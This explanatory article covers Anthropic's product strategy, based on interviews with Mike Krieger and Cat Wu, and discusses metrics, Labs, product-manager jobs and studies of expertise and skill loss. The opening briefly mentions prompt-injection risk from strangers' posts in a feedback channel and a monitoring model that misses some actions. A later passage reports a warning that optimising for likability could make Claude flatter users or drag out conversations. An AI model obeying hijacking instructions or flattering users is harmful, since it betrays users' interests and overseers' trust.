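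Giving a bot more context also adds risk. A bot that reads a feedback channel reads whatever strangers post there, including instructions meant to hijack it. For this reason, Shihipar advised companies against building their own AI bots for Slack. Anthropic uses another model to check Claude's actions before they happen, but Wu said this does not catch everything.

Anthropic itself has been slow with the third part, the application. In 2025 Krieger had watched his wife ask Claude to save some good output to her project's knowledge, the material Claude consults for that project. Claude couldn't do it. He wanted Claude to be able to change every such building block of the app through MCP. On Every's podcast in 2026 he told almost the same story, in which Claude explained to the user how to add the document by hand. He may have been retelling the earlier incident, but he still spoke of the gap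 as open. In July 2026 he gave AI Engineer another example. A user could plan software in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and then have to ask it for a paragraph to paste into Claude Code. The models were good enough by then to do the whole job, but the apps prevented them from doing it.

### The cost of starting again

If each new model makes part of a product obsolete, a company has to be willing to throw that part away. Krieger told Every that rewrites that once took a year and could kill a company now took days. Labs had built several products in full, realised they were too complicated or rested on a wrong assumption, and started again. He later described having Claude move a Labs project of a couple of hundred thousand lines from Python to TypeScript over a weekend. Claude checked the result repeatedly, but Krieger gave no figures on how well the new version matched the old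 one.

When features are easy to build, teams can be tempted to add too many. Labs overbuilt the first version of one product because each new option took only one more pull request. The combinations became hard to test before launch and hard to explain to new users. Krieger found that models were good at adding features but less good at working out which ones to cut. He preferred the approach taken with Cowork, whose minimal first version took ten days. He thought another two months and 50 more features might not have made it more useful, because nobody yet knew what users would ask for.

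A company's changes of mind also create work for its customers. About six months into Krieger's job as chief product officer, his team redesigned the Claude app and was proud of the result. Then an angry customer wrote that he had just recorded 20 hours of training videos for his company and would have to remake them all. This was around the end of 2024, before Claude Code existed, so faster coding did not cause it. But a team that can redesign its product in days can make customers redo such work more often.

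Anthropic's remedy was to keep changing the product while giving business customers more control. For instance, they could switch Cowork off for their employees from its first day. Removing features was harder. Few people used Styles, which let users set how Claude writes, but some companies depended on it, including one whose chief executive had written the house style for every employee. Krieger cited this as a reason for caution. By July 2026 Anthropic had removed Styles anyway, and he thought a newer feature, skills, did the job better. He may well be right about the product as a whole, but companies that had built routines around Styles still had to change them.

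### How to tell whether it helps

Near the end of the episode, Rachitsky read out a question Claude had written for Krieger about how to measure the product when a good conversation might take two messages or 200. Instagram had mainly measured time spent in the app, and later tried to work out how much of that time was healthy. Krieger thought this would be the wrong approach for Claude. An internal post had recently warned that it would be "very dangerous" to optimise too hard for Claude's likability, because Claude might start to flatter people or drag out conversations.

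Krieger preferred to ask whether Claude had helped someone get work done. It had recently built him a prototype in 20 to 25 minutes that he estimated would have taken him six hours, though he hadn't done the work himself to compare. He considered asking users for similar estimates but thought the survey would annoy them. He had no metric, and suspected that people become obsessed with metrics when they are trying to convince themselves that a product is working. Rachitsky suggested retention, the share of users who keep coming back, but said useful results took a long time.

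By July 2026 the Claude Code team had adopted a version of Rachitsky's suggestion. Wu told Willison that the company released a feature only after it reached a set number of active users and a set level of retention inside Anthropic. Some early customers also tried new features and gave blunt feedback. The rule can correct a product manager's judgment. Wu saw no need for a feature that lets people control Claude Code on their computer from a phone until she learned how many were using it from the couch every night.

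This addresses only part of Krieger's worry. Retention is a better measure than time spent because it doesn't penalize a tool for finishing the job quickly. It also works fairly well for coding, where flattery won't make a broken program run. But people return to tools that please them as well as tools that help them, and retention doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference matters more when someone asks Claude to judge a business plan, as Krieger often did. Anthropic's employees are also unusual users, with more skill than most customers and a professional interest in the product.

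The team's behaviour evaluations come even closer to measuring likability, because they start from what users dislike. Most users are right to be annoyed when Claude stops halfway through a job. They also dislike it when Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, though that is probably good advice for some of them at four in the morning.

Retention can also miss the kind of help that Krieger valued most. A feature that saves six hours on a prototype twice a year may fail a retention test that a feature saving five minutes every day would easily pass. To detect the larger, less frequent savings, a team would have to time people on real tasks with and without the feature and check the quality of their work. That is slow and expensive, but it measures what Krieger said he wanted to know.

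## Which product roles and skills keep their value

On Lenny's Podcast, Rachitsky asked Krieger what purpose product teams would serve once a very capable model could build products by itself. Krieger named three jobs: making AI understandable, choosing where to compete, and showing people what is already possible.

Krieger thought Anthropic had done only an "okay job" of making AI understandable, since people skilled with the tools still got far more out of them than most. He thought doing better takes empathy and an understanding of human psychology, though he admitted some bias because he had studied human-computer interaction.

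Krieger gave an example of showing people what is possible. His team demonstrated Claude's data analysis tool combined with MCP to a financial services company, and the audience was excited. Anthropic uses the term "overhang" for the gap between what its models and products can do and how people use them day to day, and Krieger thought it was huge. He saw closing this gap as a continuation of making AI understandable, but a demonstration reaches people who would never have thought of the task, while a clear interface helps those who open the app with a task already in mind.

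Anthropic has since made both jobs bigger by releasing so much. According to a transcript of Wu's April 2026 episode of Lenny's Podcast, the Claude Code team long refused to add a tutorial because it wanted the product to be intuitive. It gave in when users faced about a hundred features and asked which ten they needed. A month later, Krieger told Sources that the split between Claude, Cowork and Claude Code was "a broken abstraction we need to fix".

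Better models could take over some of this work. Claude Code can already explain and change its own settings, and Wu said an extremely strong model might need only a text box. But an empty text box doesn't show people what to ask for, so teaching them that looks like safer work than designing menus.

### Builders before the mass market

Krieger's choice of where to compete shows what he meant by strategy. He agreed with Rachitsky that ChatGPT was winning with consumers, and guessed that people on the street, if asked to name an AI company, would say ChatGPT rather than OpenAI. But he had learned at Instagram that mass adoption is "lightning in a bottle", and he thought it unwise to plan a whole company around hoping for it.

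Anthropic was already well regarded by developers, and its models were good at coding and long tasks, so Krieger chose to serve builders. He counted non-engineers as builders too, such as a member of Anthropic's legal team who had made software for his family. Krieger spent much of his time with banks and insurers that built on Claude, and later with startups, although everyone had expected him to focus heavily on consumers when he arrived.

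The choice has worked out well. In the 2026 episode, Rachitsky called Anthropic's run "otherworldly" for a company that had started far behind, and Wu credited its focus and shared mission. But it is hard to say how much the product strategy contributed, because a model that good at coding would have attracted developers under almost any strategy.

Anthropic also limited how far it would serve builders. Many of the keenest builders ran OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, on their Claude subscriptions until Anthropic stopped them in 2026. Wu said the subscriptions weren't designed for how such outside products use Claude, and that the company had to prioritize its own products and its paid developer service. Subscribers received some credits, but many were upset.

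Companies that build on Claude face the same kind of choice and also worry that Anthropic will compete with them. Krieger told Rachitsky that for the next one to three years they would be safest with deep knowledge of an industry, a close understanding of the particular person who buys the product, or a way of using AI so unfamiliar that established companies would struggle to copy it. He liked the legal AI company Harvey because its software followed a workflow that only lawyers would have come up with.

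A year later Anthropic launched Claude Design, and Krieger abruptly left the board of the design software company Figma. Figma's shares fell, though he argued that Claude Design was for people like him who aren't designers and that Figma served a different need.

### Engineers who act like founders

During his first year, Krieger kept thinking he needed more staff. He still thought so in 2025, but had decided that he needed "a couple of almost founder type engineers" even more. He meant a strong technical lead with an idea, backed by the right design and product people. His example was Cherny, the senior engineer who started Claude Code and had also worked at Instagram.

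Krieger has since organised Labs around this belief. Most of its staff are former founders, and it reviews each project every two weeks. He told Every that Labs starts a project only if someone has extreme conviction about it, preferably about the problem rather than a particular solution. When Labs looked back at projects it had wound down, it found that nobody had really believed in some of them.

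He also tries not to add people early. Artifact, his news app, hired about eight people before it found a product that enough users wanted, and they ended up debating the next step on video calls. A team of eight has 28 working relationships to maintain, compared with one for a team of two.

Claude Code shows how much one determined engineer can achieve, but we can't judge from one success how often such engineers fail. People also remember their doubts more easily after a project has failed. A fairer test would record each team's conviction at the start and compare it with the results. Krieger's own history suggests that conviction isn't enough, since he and Systrom spent almost a year on Burbn, the app that preceded Instagram, before giving up on it. The fortnightly review may matter as much as the founders, because it limits how long a committed team can keep working on a bad idea.

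### Can Claude choose the strategy?

Krieger included strategy in his list of human jobs, but earlier in the conversation he had said that the work of deciding what to build was "the next one to go". He began 2025 by writing a document on how Anthropic made products and where Claude was not yet helping.

For a year, Krieger had tested Claude by showing it drafts of his product strategy, and it had given bland suggestions, most of which he had already considered. Then he gave his plan for the second half of 2025 to Opus 4, using Claude's research tool. After a long search, it suggested an angle he had missed, and he adopted it at once.

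Krieger used to ask Claude what could be better about a strategy, but switched to telling it to "roast" the strategy. He took the idea from an essay on deliberately making the opposite of your usual mistake. A person who is too nice and tries to be brutal will probably end up merely frank, and he found that Claude behaved similarly.

The trick is worth copying, but a model told to find faults will find them even in a good plan. One way to check for this is to give it an old strategy that worked and see whether the criticism is just as harsh.

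One good suggestion from a model his company was launching that week is weak evidence that AI can choose a strategy. Krieger wrote the draft, recognised that the new angle was valuable and decided to use it. His 2026 rebuild of Burbn with Claude gives more reason for doubt. It took about two hours, and Claude added photo filters that the original never had, but Krieger suspected that they came from information the model already had about what Burbn became. In 2010, he and Systrom had faced the harder problem of simplifying an app they had overloaded with features, and he found that models are still bad at that kind of cutting.

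AI can also take over decisions that nobody meant to delegate. Krieger sometimes asks his engineers why they built something a certain way, and often learns that the model made the choice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the decisions about execution, with Claude making the rest. These decisions fall within a single task and are much smaller than whether to pursue consumers or developers, but a product contains thousands of them.

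Wu divided the work between herself and Cowork more deliberately when preparing a conference talk. She gave Cowork her notes and some drafts she disliked, and asked for an outline. Cowork searched the company's messages and launch announcements and proposed what the talk could cover. She picked the storyline and demonstrations, and Cowork spent a few hours making 20 slides. She found them too wordy and had Cowork revise them. She thought people still had better common sense than models about who has a stake in a decision and how to keep their support, though she expected models to improve at this too.

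Quick prototypes may change strategy more than AI advice does. In *Product development in the agentic era*, Jess Yan, a product manager at Anthropic, described designing a service for running AI agents. Her team reshaped it several times after trying to build with it, and she thought weeks of reviewing documents would never have revealed the same problems. She was promoting the service, but her point is plausible. Prototypes can't test a choice like Anthropic's focus on builders, though, because the results take years to appear and a company can't easily try both options.

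### One product manager in Labs

In 2025 Krieger said that engineering had changed a lot but the mix of people who make a product had not, and he thought this was mostly bad. The biggest change he had seen was that some product managers and designers now used working demos to explain their ideas.

By 2026 the mix of roles in Labs was very different. The whole group had one product manager, though it was hiring more. Its few full-time designers wrote almost as much code as the engineers did. On some projects a designer went ahead with an idea, and an engineer followed to make sure the result worked.

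Labs still hired people with deep knowledge of large software systems. Krieger described a long debate with Claude over whether a product needed Redis, a fast temporary data store, or only an ordinary Postgres database. He could argue his side only because he had used such tools before. He said models had become good at finding faults in running systems, but experience still helped in designing a sound one.

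Wu also saw the jobs merging. Almost all the product managers on her team had been engineers or wrote code for Claude Code, and she preferred to hire engineers with "product taste", the ability to tell which of tens of thousands of user requests deserve an answer and what a good one looks like. Some of them could read a complaint on Twitter and ship a fix by the end of the week with almost no help from a product manager. In July she told Willison that business sense had also become more valuable and execution somewhat less valuable, except in infrastructure, where the details still matter a lot.

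Taste is hard to assess in an interview, and people who have it can be wrong, as Wu was about controlling Claude Code from a phone. Her team has good reason for its rule of checking its judgment against actual use.

Anthropic still had 30 or 40 product managers in April 2026, according to Wu, spread across research, the developer platform, Claude Code, business customers and growth. Labs needs fewer because its experiments have few customers to look after. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, argued that Anthropic needed more, because product managers and designers struggle to keep up with fast engineers. Wu thought a company could either hire engineers with taste or hire product managers to guide the engineers it had.

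She put great weight on speed, but her account doesn't quite support the claim in Lenny's Newsletter's subtitle to her episode that "speed matters more than strategy now". She said a team moves fast when someone has set a clear goal, such as letting professional developers at large companies safely work without any permission prompts. Choosing that user and that problem is strategy on a small scale. She also admitted that her team had sacrificed consistency for speed, so some features overlapped and newcomers didn't know which to use. Somebody then has to make the product understandable again, which was the first job on Krieger's list.

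### Fewer product managers, more openings

Nikhyl Singhal, a former product executive at Meta and Google, was much gloomier about the profession. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Why half of product managers are in trouble*, he forecast that half of today's product managers are at risk and that companies will shed 30,000 people and rehire 8,000. He said that the "information mover" would become "a dinosaur" and that anyone who doesn't love building things is in trouble. Singhal runs a community and a coaching service for product leaders, so he benefits if they feel they must reinvent themselves. Still, Wu and Krieger describe the same shift from coordinating to building.

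Hiring data show that demand for product managers has grown since early 2023. *State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported more than 7,300 open product management jobs at technology companies worldwide in March 2026, 75% above the low of early 2023 and nearly 20% more than at the start of the year. Openings for designers had stayed roughly flat since 2023, at about 5,700. The data came from the job tracker TrueUp, whose *Product Manager Job Report* (2026) showed slightly fewer product management openings in April, at 7,128. Only about 35% of those jobs were at entry or middle level.

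Mind the Product's *What the data tells us about tech and PM lay offs* (2026) reported that American technology companies employed 28% fewer product managers in June 2026 than at the peak in 2022. The number of vice presidents fell by 38% and the number of managers by 31%, while the number of senior staff who don't manage anyone fell by only 21%.

One set of figures is global and the other American, but both can be right even if they cover the same market. If a company cuts its product managers from 100 to 72 and its openings later rise from three to five, openings are up by two thirds, but the company still has far fewer product managers than before. Some advertised jobs may also never lead to a hire, and job seekers have complained about such "ghost positions".

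The pattern of cuts fits the idea that companies value people who make things over people who coordinate them. A fall of 28% over four years is serious, but it is less than half the profession, and it is not clear that AI caused it. The decline began in 2022, well before agents like Claude Code, and companies had other reasons to remove layers of management.

### Will skill with AI tools last?

Krieger told Rachitsky that using AI well was a skill worth learning, and compared it to being good at Google when he was in middle school. Knowing how to phrase a search was an advantage then, but it shrank as Google became good at interpreting what people meant.

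Some AI skills are already losing value too. In 2025, Krieger recommended telling Claude Code to "think hard" and using an Anthropic tool that rewrites prompts with formatting tags a person wouldn't think to add. A year later, the Claude Code team was deleting most of its carefully written instructions because newer models did better without them.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions helps to show which skills might keep their value longer. It covered about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the script had to enforce.

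A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, versus 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

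Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice, and going from intermediate to expert added little. Knowing how to program mattered less than one might expect. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are practised at giving directions or more likely to say so when they get what they wanted.

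Experts also seemed to get much more work out of each instruction. Per prompt, Claude took about 12 actions for experts and five for novices, and wrote more than five times as much for experts. But much of that gap comes from experts bringing different work. After controlling for this and other differences, Anthropic found that each step up in expertise went with 9% more actions and 13% more output, which compounds to about 41% and 63% over the four steps from novice to expert.

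The study has serious limits. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and it left out sessions that ran without a person taking part. The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so a user who flounders after Claude misunderstands a request may look like a novice because the session went badly.

The study also did not test Krieger's comparison with Google directly, because its measure mixes knowledge of the subject with skill at directing an AI. But it makes his advice more specific. A product manager who understands insurance claims well enough to notice a wrong answer probably has a more lasting advantage than one who has memorised prompting tricks. Anthropic noted that if this advantage starts to shrink, models may be supplying the judgment that users now bring, but it did not report such a decline.

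### Coral at breakfast

Krieger wouldn't guess what jobs his children would have, but he wanted them to be curious and think for themselves. When his oldest, who was nearly six, asked about physics or the solar system at breakfast, Krieger's first instinct had been to see how Claude would answer. The family now starts by asking how they could find out, perhaps with an experiment, and "ask Claude" can't be the whole answer.

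Krieger's favourite moment came when his daughter told him something about coral, either that it is alive or that it is an animal. He wasn't sure and suggested checking. "You can ask Claude, but I know I'm right," she said. Coral is both, so she was right, but Krieger was pleased mainly that she hadn't relied on the AI to think for her, because he said it will sometimes be wrong.

Claude had raised the same worry in a question it wrote for Rachitsky, about how Krieger would build features that didn't turn it into a crutch. Krieger described a tension between a model that works alone and returns with an answer and one that keeps consulting the user. The first leaves people little to do, but the second can be tiresome, and he thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet had asked too many follow-up questions. He liked to say at work that "Claude has no chill," because in a Slack channel it spoke up either far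 too much or too little. He wanted researchers to teach it when to involve people, so that it would help them think rather than only giving them answers.

This is a reasonable aim for a product, but it doesn't settle whether people lose skills. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested a related question in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish the task significantly faster. The engineers who asked the assistant to explain things learned much more than those who mostly had it write the code.

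The trial was small and measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost skills they already had. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. If asking for explanations does help, improving how Claude converses would solve only part of the problem, because a user in a hurry can still ask for the finished code and skip the explanation.
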